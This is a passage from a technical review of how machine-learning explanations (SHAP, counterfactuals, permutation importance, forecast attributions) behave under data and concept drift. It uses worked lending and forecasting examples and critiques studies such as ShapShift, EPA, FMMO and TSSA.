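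A random forest for breast cancer data predicted a mean malignancy rate 25.3 percentage points lower for later cases than for cases reported in January 1989. The worst tree left 31.2% of this fall unexplained, and the best left 0.4%. The best tree attributed most of the fall to a higher proportion of cases with a low score for normal nucleoli.

An explanation that leaves only a small part unexplained isn't necessarily the only possible one. Another tree in the same forest might explain nearly as much with different subgroups. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that each subgroup's contribution also depends on which others are in the analysis, and they recommend always presenting all the factors together. They also note that a hospital can't use the method to find out why the proportion changed, which might be because of a biological difference between patients or a new way of testing.

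### ShapShift on census data

The main evaluation covers 250 shifts in US census data, with 50 pairs of state-and-year combinations for each of five prediction tasks. The average unexplained part was below 6% for every type of model, though a few shifts left much more unexplained. For single decision trees, the unexplained part is always 0 because the splits and leaves completely determine the mean.

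To check the contributions, Bewley and colleagues reweighted the old cases so that one proportion at a time matched the new data, and measured how far the mean prediction moved. The median correlation between these movements and the contributions was above 0.998. The check is not fully independent, because ShapShift also works by changing one proportion at a time. For a single tree, the reweighted mean is one of the inputs to the Shapley formula.

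The researchers also departed from normal use by training each model on data from both of the populations they compared, so the model had already learned from the "new" cases. A lender cannot train its model on future applicants. The arithmetic would still work for the lender's model, but a substitute tree might leave more unexplained where the model extrapolates.

One example is a model that predicts public health insurance coverage. Its average prediction rose from 0.29 to 0.35 between two artificial mixtures of states. The largest contribution to the rise, 0.042, came from a fall in the proportion of disabled people who lived in Alaska, from 78% to 29%. The model predicted less coverage for disabled people there than elsewhere. Monitoring the inputs could have revealed that fewer people came from Alaska, but not that this change accounted for most of the rise.

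ShapShift explains changes in predictions, so it misses the same kind of change that explanation shift misses. In the recession example, every proportion and the average prediction stay the same, so there is no change in the average prediction for ShapShift to divide.

### Shifts with a known cause

Nobody knows why a model's predictions differ between Kansas and California, so census data can't show whether a method identifies the right cause. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) created shifts whose cause they knew. Their method, EPA, comes from the same J.P. Morgan research group as ShapShift, but it mainly estimates how many errors a model makes on new data whose outcomes aren't known.

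EPA weights the old loans so that they resemble the new ones. Suppose 80% of the old loans had low rates and the model was wrong about 10% of them. The other 20% had high rates and the model was wrong about 30% of those, so the overall error was 14%. If half of the new loans have high rates, each old low-rate loan gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each old high-rate loan a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%, which gives the lender an estimate of the model's error on the new loans before any of them goes bad.

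With many features, countless sets of weights would produce a match. EPA chooses the set closest to equal weights, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, so that a handful of old loans don't dominate the estimate. In practice, it sorts each feature and the model's predictions into ten bins and matches the proportion of cases in each bin.

To find the cause of a shift, EPA weights the old data to match the new data on only some of the features, then checks how closely the weighted data resemble the new data as a whole. If matching the interest rate also reproduces the new incomes and payments, the rate alone can account for the shift. Among the sets of features that do about equally well, EPA chooses the smallest. Because it selects features by how similar the data become, not by their effect on the model, it would choose the hour of application in the earlier example even though the model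 doesn't use it.

For the main test, Amoukou and colleagues split three datasets on one feature at a time. They split numerical features at the median, then used one half plus a tenth of the other as the old data and the rest as the new data. This produced 292 shifts, and in each one the correct answer was the feature they had split on. In most groups of shifts, EPA identified that feature more often than two versions of an earlier method, SEES. Its advantage was largest in a second test that also changed the proportion of positive outcomes, where its accuracy was up to 60% higher.

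These conditions favor EPA, which assumes that a small set of features drives the shift. That assumption may not hold when a recession changes who applies, how much they borrow and what they earn.

When only the inputs had shifted, the error estimates were off by 0.007 to 0.014 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the proportion of positive outcomes had changed too, they were off by 0.031 to 0.064. EPA was still more accurate than the other methods in nearly every group. But Amoukou and colleagues point out that no reweighting method can be expected to work if the old and new populations are truly incompatible. In the recession example, EPA would estimate the same error as before because the old loans already match the new ones.

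### Stable rankings and rising false positives

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) warn in *FMMO* that attributions can look stable while a model does more harm. Their monitoring framework, also called FMMO, combines four checks. The first tests whether a classifier can tell old inputs from new ones, and the second estimates performance from the model's confidence. The other two compare the most important features before and after the drift, one using TreeSHAP and the other using a small decision tree that imitates the model. A warning from any check triggers an audit.

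Their most striking result concerns COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants for predicting who will reoffend. They added drift to age and race and measured how often a random forest wrongly predicted that someone would reoffend:

| Drift | Group | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Protected | 37.8% → 70.4% | 63.9% → 59.8% |
| High | Privileged | 10.2% → 36.2% | 68.0% → 63.6% |
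| Low | Protected | 37.8% → 44.5% | 63.9% → 63.1% |
| Low | Privileged | 10.2% → 13.2% | 68.0% → 67.7% |

In the COMPAS experiments with normally distributed noise, TreeSHAP's ten most important features and their order did not change. Zafar and colleagues conclude that an auditor who relied on SHAP would overlook growing discrimination.

The result is a good reason not to rely on rankings, but it doesn't show that the attributions themselves were stable. Under high drift, false-positive rates rose by 26 to 33 percentage points, yet accuracy fell by only about 4 points. The model must also have gained many correct positive predictions, so it was predicting reoffending for far more people than before. Since Shapley values add up to the prediction, their distribution must have shifted too. The detector of Mougan and colleagues, or a simple count of positive predictions, would probably have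 detected the change. A ranking by average absolute attribution discards this information, which may also be why the order of feature importance did worst in their census experiment.

Whether discrimination grew depends on the measure. Under high drift, both groups' false-positive rates rose sharply. The gap between them widened from 27.7 to 34.2 percentage points, but the ratio fell from 3.7 to 1.9.

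The case for FMMO as a detector is weak. It triggered an alert in all 22 combinations of data, drift and model, as would a monitor that always raised an alarm. One alert was for a random forest whose AUC on consumer spending data only fell from 87.00% to 86.99%. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments concentrate on real drift and that more tests of false alarms are needed. The imitation tree is a particular problem because they refitted it on the drifted data. Small trees can choose different features when the sample changes, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with drift.

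Most of the drift was artificial noise, except in the consumer spending survey, where the models were trained on data from 2017–2019 and tested on data from 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The random forest's AUC fell from 85.9% to 84.5%, and its top five features kept their order. Gradient boosting's AUC fell further, from 85.6% to 82.9%, and only two of its top five features kept their places. The top-five ranking therefore changed only in the model whose AUC fell more, but two models on one dataset are too few to establish a pattern.

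FMMO's live checks do not include the false-positive rates that revealed the harm in the COMPAS data. The researchers could calculate those rates only in retrospect, because the calculation requires outcomes.

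## Explaining a model that is updated as the data change

A lender whose model has become inaccurate will usually retrain it on recent loans. It can then explain the new model the same way it explained the old one and compare the two explanations. Stefanowski considers such repeated snapshots of limited use for explaining how and why a system has changed.

If the attribution of a borrower's interest rate has doubled since the last snapshot, the rate may have risen, the new model may give it more weight, or both. The two attributions alone don't show which.

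### Splitting a change between the model and the input

Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, apply the Shapley formula to this problem. The two players are the model and the input, and the payoff is the change in the output for one person.

Take a model with a single feature. The old model is 2x, and the person has x = 4, so the output is 8. The new model is 3x, and the person now has x = 5, so the output is 15. To divide the rise of 7, the method replaces the model and the input one at a time, in both possible orders:

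| Order | Due to the model | Due to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes first | 3×4 − 2×4 = 4 | 3×5 − 3×4 = 3 |
| Input changes first | 3×5 − 2×5 = 5 | 2×5 − 2×4 = 2 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Changing only the model adds 4 points, changing only the input adds 2, and changing both adds 7. The average assigns half of the extra point to the model and half to the input.

Write f₁ and x₁ for the old model and input, and f₂ and x₂ for the new ones. The two shares are

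model: ½ [f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₁)] + ½ [f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₂)]

input: ½ [f₁(x₂) − f₁(x₁)] + ½ [f₂(x₂) − f₂(x₁)].

For a linear model, each feature's share is its average weight times the change in its value, here 2.5 × 1. The model's share is the sum, over all features, of the change in the feature's weight times its average value, here 1 × 4.5. For other models, each feature can be a separate player alongside the model. The number of combinations then doubles with each added feature, but Budhathoki and colleagues could compute the shares within minutes for up to 30 features.

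This calculation compares the new output for a person with the old output for the same person, so unlike SHAP, it needs no reference sample. A lender therefore doesn't have to worry about whether its reference loans have changed too.

Averaging over both orders is not always necessary. If the lender changed its model in January and the person's input changed in February, an analyst can calculate the shares in that order, which gives 4 and 3. Financial forecasters often replace inputs one at a time in a chosen order. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) warns that a different order can materially change the amount attributed to each input, so an analyst who uses a single order should have a reason for it.

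The shares can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the model changes from x to −x while the person's value changes from 1 to −1. The output is 1 before and after, and both shares are 0. Budhathoki and colleagues call such cases contrived. A lender can guard against them by checking all four outputs in the formula, which here are 1, −1, −1 and 1.

Their main example uses survey data on the earnings of 595 heads of household in the United States in 1976 and 1982. They fitted a linear model for each year and attributed 76% of the average rise in earnings to the change in the model and 24% to changes in people's circumstances, mainly their additional work experience. They explain the model's share by noting that the weight for having a white-collar job fell from 0.43 to 0.26. But a smaller positive weight lowers predicted earnings, so it cannot account for a rise. Inflation, which they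 don't discuss, is a more likely cause if the survey recorded earnings in each year's dollars, since consumer prices rose by about 70% over the period. The method measures how much of a change came from the model, but it doesn't explain why the model changed.

### Updating importance with every case

The split works well for a lender that retrains once a year. Stream learners update their model after every observation, so they would need a new explanation each time. Recomputing feature importance over the whole stream at every step takes too long and requires storing all the data. Using only a recent window of cases takes less time and storage, but the estimates become noisier.

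Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, in *Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects*, describe a general solution, in which each new case slightly adjusts the previous explanation. The rule is

φ_t = (1 − α) φ_{t−1} + α λ_t,

where φ_t is the explanation at time t, λ_t is the result for the newest case under the current model, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast old results lose their influence.

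The definition of λ_t determines which explanation the rule produces:

- **Permutation importance:** λ_t is the increase in the model's error on the new case when the feature's value comes from an earlier case instead.
- **SAGE (Shapley additive global importance):** the method adds features in random orders and records how much each one reduces the model's error. Unlike permutation importance, it divides the credit between features that carry the same information.
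- **Partial dependence:** λ_t is the model's output for the new case with the feature set to a chosen value. Repeating this for a range of values updates the whole curve.

For example, suppose the model gives a 10% risk of default to a loan that the borrower then repays, so its error is 0.10. Replacing the loan's interest rate with that of another loan raises the predicted risk to 30% and the error to 0.30, so λ_t is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If the importance of the interest rate was 0.05 and α is 0.01, the new importance is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0515.

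Permutation importance and SAGE need the true outcome. A lender may have to wait years for it, so these methods are better suited to predictions that can soon be checked, such as electricity prices. Partial dependence uses only the model's output, so it doesn't require waiting for the outcome.

### How fast to forget

A large α makes the explanation respond quickly but also makes it noisy. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* relates α to a window of N cases by the formula α = 2 / (N + 1) and finds values between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable. The table compares these two values. Its last two rows are calculations that assume independent cases.

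| | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent window | 1,999 cases | 199 cases |
| Cases until the importance reflects half of a sudden change | 693 | 69 |
| Random variation, relative to that of a single case | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The right α depends on how the data change. In *Explainability and Interpretability in Concept and Data Drift*, Pelosi, Cacciagrano and Piangerelli (2025) distinguish four patterns: sudden drift, gradual drift (in which old and new conditions coexist for a while), incremental drift (in which the relationship changes in small steps) and recurrent drift. A small α is adequate for slow changes but not for sudden ones, and it can mislead when drift is recurrent. If two sets of conditions alternate every 250 cases, an α of 0.001 nearly averages the importance across them, and the result may be wrong for both.

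The *iPFI* paper proves that for a fixed model, the expected error of the estimate shrinks towards zero as more cases arrive. For a changing model, the bound on this error grows with the difference between the current model and earlier ones, because the estimate still includes results from those earlier models. The proofs also assume that the data come from a single distribution. The guarantees are therefore weakest just after a drift, when a lender would most want to rely on the explanation. The evidence for that situation comes from experiments.

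### What the stream experiments found

The first experiment tested the incremental method on fixed models and five datasets. The researchers scaled the importance values to between 0 and 1, then added up their differences from ordinary permutation importance across all features. The median total was between 0.01 and 0.13, so the incremental method is a good approximation of ordinary permutation importance when the model and data stay fixed.

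The second experiment used a generated stream of 20,000 cases, with the rule for the outcome changing after 10,000. The old rule used salary and age, and the new one used education and age. An adaptive random forest, which replaces outdated trees, learned from the stream as it arrived. The importance of salary and education, computed incrementally, shifted soon after the change and stayed close to values computed in batches. The forest also relied on commission, which the rule did not use but which depended directly on salary.

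On real electricity data, the importance of the features sometimes changed while the model's accuracy did not visibly change. Someone monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed that the model had begun to rely on different features.

The replacement values must also be recent. Uniform sampling draws them from all earlier cases with equal probability. Geometric sampling keeps a fixed number of cases and replaces one at random whenever a new case arrives, so the values are more likely to come from recent cases. The two did about equally well for fixed models. But when the researchers swapped the values of the most important feature in the electricity data with those of another feature partway through the stream, only geometric sampling stayed close to the batch results. Uniform sampling combined new cases with outdated values, which produced inputs unlike any current data.

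These tests used batch permutation importance as the correct answer. The incremental version tracked it, but has the same problems with correlated features as the batch version.

Incremental importance also doesn't separate a change in the model from a change in the inputs. The importance of the interest rate may rise because it has more weight in the model, or because rates now vary more between borrowers. A lender could check by keeping a frozen copy of its old model and updating the importance estimates for both models by the same rule. If the importance also rises for the frozen copy, the new data are at least part of the reason.

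### Predicting when a case was recorded

Some methods explain the drift itself instead of the model that adapts to it. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues proposed a general way to do this in *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* (2023). They train a second model to predict when each case was recorded. If the data have not drifted, a case contains no information about its date, so the model does no better than chance. If the model can predict the date, any ordinary explanation method can show which features it uses.

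The idea resembles the detector for explanation shift, which uses attributions to distinguish old cases from new ones. Here the second model uses the data directly, so the result describes the loans whether or not the lender's model uses the features that changed. The earlier method in *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (2020) worked only for separate points in time with well-defined changes between them.

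A feature can reveal the date without being the source of the drift. If market rates rise, monthly installments rise too, and a model could use either to recognize recent loans. Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, try to distinguish the features where drift starts from those that change as a result. They add time as a variable to a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. No arrow can lead to time, because nothing in the data affects the date. Drift enters through the features that have an arrow directly from time. If installments add no information about the date once the interest rate is known, the graph has an arrow from time to the rate and another from the rate to installments.

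One definition of an explanation is a set of features that someone could control to bring back the old data. For example, suppose a sprinkler switches off in the evening and whenever it rains. The street is dry one evening because the sprinkler is off. Turning it on would make the street wet again, but leaving it on in the rain would break the usual relation between sprinkler and weather. To restore the old conditions completely, someone must either control the weather as well or set the sprinkler according to the weather.

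For their tests, Komnick and colleagues generated data from models of census records and Portuguese students' results, with abrupt changes that they had chosen themselves. They ran each scenario ten times:

| Scenario | Features that changed directly | Runs that identified all of them |
|---|---|---|
| More women in STEM jobs | Occupation | 9 |
| Inflation | Capital gains, capital losses, income | 8 |
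| Support program for girls | School support | 10 |

The rest of the graph was much less accurate. In tests on the original data, the standard algorithm found 19 of the 38 arrows in the census graph and 8 of the 26 in the student graph, and it reversed 16 of the student arrows. A lender could therefore use the method to find where a strong, sudden drift entered the data, but should be more careful about using the graph to decide what else to control, because that decision depends on the arrows that the algorithm often got wrong.

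A prototype is a case that represents many similar ones. Stefanowski describes work with Karolczak in which they chose prototypes to represent the predictions of a tree ensemble, then compared the prototypes from before and after a possible drift. Their measures include how far the prototypes moved and how many cases switched to a different prototype. In experiments on synthetic and real data streams, these measures helped to detect drift, and plots of the prototypes' features helped to trace its causes.

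### Counterfactual explanations for groups

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would lead to a different prediction. Formally, if the model f assigns class c to a case x₀, and the person would prefer class c′, a counterfactual is a point x′ close to x₀ with f(x′) = c′. It is valid if this equality holds.

The earlier model scores loans as 4 × interest rate + other debts (in thousands of dollars). If the lender refuses applicants who score 50 or more, an applicant with a rate of 10% and other debts of $14,000 is refused with a score of 54. With other debts of $9,000, the score would be 49, so "reduce your debts to $9,000" is a valid counterfactual.

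A group counterfactual is a single change that would reverse the prediction for most members of a group, such as paying off $5,000 of debt. Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, compare these changes before and after a drift. Their method first finds a counterfactual for every case. It then repeatedly merges nearby cases that need a change in a similar direction, until a few groups remain. After the drift, it repeats the procedure with the updated model and matches each old group to the nearest new one.

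They combine this with two simpler comparisons, the average value of each feature within each class and the average difference between the predictions of the old and new models. They tested the combination on three synthetic datasets with two features:

| What changed | Average difference between the models | What the groups showed |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of cases disappeared | About 0 | One group was missing, and the changes needed in others shifted moderately |
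| Two clusters exchanged class labels | About 0.5 | The changes needed reversed direction |
| Some clusters moved, and the boundary between the classes changed | 0.1 | One group moved and needed a different change, and another disappeared |

The second case is the most convincing. The inputs did not move but the class averages changed a lot, and the groups showed that this was due to new labels rather than a shift in the clusters.

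In the first case, Stępka and Stefanowski conclude that the model's counterfactual logic had changed even though its predictions had not. But their method favors counterfactuals in regions with plenty of data. When a cluster disappears, those regions change, so the recommended changes can shift even if the model stays the same. An analyst could check this by computing the groups for the old model on the new data, one of the two combinations missing from the split between model and input.

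They also acknowledge that their method relies on data that form clear clusters. Loan applications may not form such clusters, and the grouping could then change from one run to the next.

### How quickly counterfactual advice expires

A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would change a particular model's prediction, so it may no longer work after the model is updated. In their 2026 study of concept drift, Kostrzewa and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained each initial model on 1,000 cases and generated counterfactuals for it. They then updated the model on another 2,000 cases as the data drifted gradually, and checked whether the original counterfactuals still worked.

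They used two kinds of model, a logistic regression and an adaptive Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows and revises its branches as data arrive), and three standard synthetic streams. In the Rotating Hyperplane stream, the boundary between the classes turns steadily, like the hand of a clock. The counterfactuals came from RobX, a method designed to produce advice that survives changes to the model. The table shows the proportion that were still valid at the end, averaged over five repetitions:

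| Stream | Logistic regression | Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating Hyperplane | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Sine | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SEA | 1.00 | 0.99 |

About two thirds of the advice became invalid in the first stream and almost none in the last. The figure of 0.35 has a standard deviation of 0.34, so the result for the tree varied widely between repetitions. The near-perfect results for SEA also depend on RobX. Counterfactuals from Growing Spheres, which looks for the closest valid point to the original case, lost validity on SEA with the tree. Robust advice thus stayed valid under one kind of drift but not another, and an applicant cannot know in advance which kind will occur.

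These proportions leave out people whose original application the updated model would accept, since they no longer need advice. But some of them may already have followed it, and when a boundary rotates, the new model can accept someone's old circumstances and refuse their new ones. The study does not count such failures.

### Repairing a counterfactual

Kostrzewa and colleagues propose adjusting old counterfactuals instead of generating new ones. After every ten cases, their method checks each counterfactual against the current model. If the counterfactual is no longer valid, or the model gives the desired class a probability below 0.6, the method moves it a short distance. The direction combines a correction with a weaker pull towards the person's original case.

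They tested two versions. The simpler one moves the counterfactual towards recent cases that belong to the desired class and that the current model classifies correctly. The other makes small random changes to the counterfactual and fits a local linear model to the resulting probabilities, as LIME does. It then moves the counterfactual in the direction that most raises the probability of the desired class, and occasionally towards recent cases.

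The simpler version kept at least 99% of the counterfactuals valid on every stream, and the other version at least 95%. The repaired counterfactuals also lay among real cases of the desired class much more often than those from Growing Spheres did.

The price was a larger change for the person. The table gives the average distance from the original case for the logistic regression, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1:

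| Method | Rotating Hyperplane | Sine | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original counterfactual, never updated | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Simpler repair | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| New counterfactual from RobX | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| New counterfactual from Growing Spheres | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

On the Rotating Hyperplane, repaired counterfactuals and new ones from Growing Spheres and RobX were all valid, but the repaired ones were about twice as far from the original case as those from Growing Spheres. The RobX counterfactuals were also closer than the repaired ones and were surrounded by more cases of the desired class. The argument for repair therefore depends on computing time. With the tree on that stream, 200 rounds of repairs took about 2.4 seconds, compared with 8.4 seconds for running RobX once at the end. The difference matters if a system must keep all its advice current at all times. A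 lender that checks the advice only when an applicant returns could easily wait 8.4 seconds.

Kostrzewa and colleagues describe their study as an initial proof of concept. The data streams are synthetic, have few features and drift gradually, so the proportions don't estimate how much real credit advice expires. Estimating that would require running successive versions of a lender's model on the advice it gave to past applicants.

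### An applicant who follows old advice

Suppose the applicant with $14,000 of debt spends a year paying off $5,000, as advised. Meanwhile, the lender retrains its model, and the new score is 4.5 × interest rate + other debts. The applicant returns with a rate of 10% and debts of $9,000. The score is 45 + 9 = 54, the same as before, and the lender refuses the application again.

Someone who compared only the two scores would conclude that paying off the debt had achieved nothing. The split between model and input gives a different answer:

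- **Input:** lower debts reduce the score by 5 points under either model.
- **Model:** the greater weight on the interest rate adds 5 points whether the debts are $14,000 or $9,000.

The applicant did what the lender asked, and the new model cancelled the benefit.

The advice from a repaired counterfactual would now be to reduce debts to below $5,000. This is correct for the new model, but it helps only if the lender sends it to the applicant before the year ends. Even then, the applicant may have chosen to pay off debt because they could afford to pay $5,000 but not $9,000. The repair method would not account for this, because it measures distance from the original application, not from what the applicant has already done or can still afford.

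The lender could instead put an expiry date on its advice. Until then, it would use the model that produced the advice to judge returning applicants who had followed it. This would protect the applicants, but the lender would bear the cost if the old model had become inaccurate. If the new model gives more weight to interest rates because borrowers with high rates now default more often, some applicants who meet the old conditions will be worse risks than the lender expected. A shorter period limits that cost but leaves applicants less time to act, so the lender needs to know how long its advice usually remains valid to choose a sensible date.

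## Explaining forecasts

In the two studies of static and dynamic importance, "dynamic forecasting" means running a trained classifier on altered cases, such as loans with higher interest rates. A forecast in the ordinary sense predicts how a quantity will develop over time, such as a shop's sales next month or tomorrow's demand for electricity. Neither study includes a forecast of this kind.

### What time adds

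Many of a forecasting model's inputs are past values of the quantity it predicts, known as lags. The number of inputs grows quickly. For example, 24 hourly readings of 14 weather variables make 336 inputs. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, warn that giving each lag its own attribution fragments the explanation. An economist usually wants the total contribution of interest rates, not that of the rate five months ago. Some methods therefore treat all lags of a variable as one player in the Shapley formula, and others group neighboring time steps into windows.

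Neighboring values also depend on each other. If a method replaces one hour's temperature in July with a value from January, it creates a single hour of winter temperature in the middle of summer, a pattern the model has never seen. The extrapolation problem that correlated features cause in loan data is therefore hard to avoid here.

Some inputs to a forecasting model describe the future. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish those known in advance, such as holidays, from those that are themselves forecasts, such as tomorrow's temperature. They had no archived weather forecasts for their study of electricity demand in southwest Germany, so they used weather data reconstructed afterwards as "perfect forecasts". Their attributions for temperature therefore describe a model with better weather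 information than a grid operator would have when making a forecast.

Leaving out a future input affects the explanation too. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, trained a neural network on 174,685 series of grocery sales and gave it past promotions but not planned ones. Kechyn then compared the size of the attributions on promotion days with their size on other days for 40 series. The median ratio was 1.02, and only about 20% of the series had a ratio above 2. These ratios don't show that promotions rarely matter, because the model had no information about promotions during the 16 days it was forecasting.

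### When a plan changes

Suppose a shop uses the model

next month's sales = 0.8 × this month's sales − 0.5 × next month's planned price,

with sales in thousands of units and the price in dollars, both measured as differences from their long-run averages. If these averages are the reference, each attribution is simply that feature's term in the sum. This month's sales are 10 above average. The manager first plans a price $4 above average, then changes it to $4 below.

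| | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of this month's sales | +8 | +8 |
| Attribution of the planned price | −2 | +2 |
| Forecast, relative to average | 6 | 10 |

The price now raises the forecast instead of lowering it, although the model, the reference data and the sales records have not changed. The split between model and input assigns the whole rise of 4 to the input. A plan can change several times in an afternoon, so the shop should store the plan's version with each explanation.

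This is the what-if setting as long as the manager is only trying out prices. The altered case is more realistic than most of the altered loans, because the new price cannot change this month's sales, which have already happened. Once the shop adopts the price, the altered case becomes real.

To forecast sales two months ahead, the model uses its own forecast for next month, since the actual sales are not known yet. Under the original plan, and with an average price in the second month, the result is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. An explanation could attribute all of this to next month's forecast sales, or it could trace that forecast back to its own inputs, which gives 6.4 from this month's sales and −1.6 from next month's price. After the revision, the forecast for the second month is 8, and next month's price contributes +1.6. The explanation for the second month has changed even though the planned price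 for that month has not.

### A moving base value

Hertel and colleagues explained time-series foundation models, which are trained on many different series and accept histories of any length. These models can run with some inputs missing, so SHAP doesn't need a sample of values to replace them. They divided the inputs into seven groups: four stretches of past demand, plus temperature, sunshine and holidays. Calculating the groups' SHAP values exactly then takes only 2⁷ = 128 model runs per forecast. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) extends the approach to two more models.

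These attributions still depend on a reference. Hertel and colleagues set the base value, which is the output when every group is absent, to the average demand over the previous 48 weeks or year, so it changes with the date of the forecast. The Shapley formula subtracts 1/7 of the base value from each group's attribution. If the average rises by 70 megawatts and all the other outputs stay the same, every attribution falls by 10 megawatts, including the one for holidays.

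### Testing at successive dates

A lender can choose its held-out loans at random. If a shop chose its test days at random, it might train a sales model on Tuesday and Thursday and test it on Wednesday. The test would be too easy, because sales on neighboring days are similar and the model would have learned from a day after the one it predicts. For a realistic test, the developer trains the model on data up to a certain date, forecasts the following days, then moves the date forward and repeats. The developer can keep the model fixed, which is the shifted-data setting if conditions change, or retrain it at each date, which is the updated-model setting.

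Hertel and colleagues reserved October 2024 to September 2025 for testing and made a 24-hour forecast at every hour, so nearly every hour of that year has 24 forecasts. An analyst could explain each one and compare the explanations to see how they change as new information arrives, while the outcome stays the same. Lenders can also split their data by date. *CredWise* (2026), for example, uses 2007–2016 to train a credit model and compares the SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018.

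Averaging over all the dates would discard much of this information. Suppose the price has an average absolute attribution of 0.5 during 30 quiet months and 5 during a six-month price war. The three-year average is 1.25, which is wrong for both periods. Signed attributions can cancel out. García-García and colleagues give the example of a stock-return model in which the "value" factor could raise predictions during a recovery and lower them in a liquidity crisis. Comparing only the first and last dates, as *TSExplain* (2022) points out for business data, misses how the explanation develops in between.

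### Benchmarks for forecasting models

Recent benchmarks replace the inputs that an attribution method ranks highest and measure the effect on the forecast or its error. *NVExplain* (2026) replaces the highest-ranked lags with the average value of the series and reports the percentage of forecast steps at which the method passes:

| Dataset | Random ranking | Attention weights | Integrated Gradients | TimeSHAP | NVExplain, "flow" version | NVExplain, full version |
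|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.8 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 | 59.9 |
| Influenza | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 | 50.6 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 | 72.1 |

Attention weights, which some neural networks use to combine their inputs, did worse than a random ranking on two of the four datasets. TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, scored between 44.4% and 99.1% across the datasets. A method's good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

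*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) gives every lag of every feature its own attribution for each step of the forecast. The payoff in its Shapley formula is the negative squared error, so a positive value means an input made the forecast more accurate. Nobody can calculate the error until the outcome is known, so these attributions can't explain a forecast at the time someone acts on it. If the payoff is the prediction instead, a linear forecaster gets the same attributions as in the sales example.

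The first test of the method used two artificial features that were almost copies of each other. Removing them one at a time gave the pair only 50% of its joint value, because each could take the other's place. The Shapley estimate was 104% of that value.

They then deleted inputs in ranked order on three datasets, using three kinds of model, each trained three times per dataset. TempShap's ranking did better than removing one input at a time in 26 of the 27 runs, and better than PAX-TS, a method based on small local changes, in 24. When they ignored the sign of the attributions, TempShap did better than PAX-TS in only 14.

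TempShap's advantage disappeared when the test filled in deleted values based on the remaining inputs instead of using the average. TempShap also replaces values with the average, so part of its success came from using the same replacement as the test. Zhao and colleagues computed and tested the rankings on windows from the same shuffled test period, so they did not test whether a ranking would still work for later dates.

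Kechyn proposes explaining forecasts by revealing groups of inputs in a fixed order. In a test on 30 randomly chosen sales series, masking inputs in order of importance changed the forecasts faster than masking them in random order, with an average gap of 0.22. The standard deviation between series was 0.24, so we can infer little about any single product from the average. Kechyn also seems to have ranked the inputs by SHAP values in this test. If so, the result supports the SHAP ranking more than the proposed method.

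In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) build the explanation into the forecaster, which learns to mask most of its inputs. They report accurate forecasts from 14–20% of the observations, and more faithful explanations than they got from methods applied after training. A company would have to replace its existing model to benefit.

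### Attributing lost accuracy

Even a faithful attribution doesn't explain why a hospital's model has become less accurate. Liu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Going Beyond Static* with Time-Series Shift Attribution (TSSA). They study time-series classifiers, not forecasters, and keep the model fixed.

TSSA summarizes each patient's measurements by properties such as their average, trend, short-term variability and number of abrupt changes. To score a property S, it compares the model's errors on old and new patients who are alike in every other property:

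Attr(S) = E[R_new(X₋S) − R_old(X₋S)],

where X₋S stands for all the properties except S, and R is the model's expected error given those properties. For example, if old and new patients match in everything except the trend in blood pressure, any remaining difference in error counts towards that trend.

Exact matches are rare, so TSSA trains models to predict the errors in each dataset and another model to predict which dataset a patient comes from. The estimate is consistent if either the error models or the dataset model is correct. The old and new patients must still overlap, and TSSA drops patients who almost certainly belong to one dataset.

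TSSA uses the outcomes, so unlike SHAP, its scores can change when P(Y|X) changes. But a change that none of the properties captures affects every score, so the scores need not add up to the total loss. Closely related properties can also mask each other's effects. If the average and maximum blood pressure rise together, matching patients on one nearly matches them on the other, and neither may stand out.

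Liu and colleagues tested TSSA on intensive-care records of 23,100 patients:

| Prediction | Training data → test data | Accuracy | Highest-scoring property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Average age 57 → 77 | 87.7% → 73.8% | Age |
| Death | Last 24 hours → first 24 hours | 90.0% → 76.2% | Trend in physical activity score |
| Need for a ventilator | First day → second day, other patients | 93.7% → 81.3% | A property of the platelet count |

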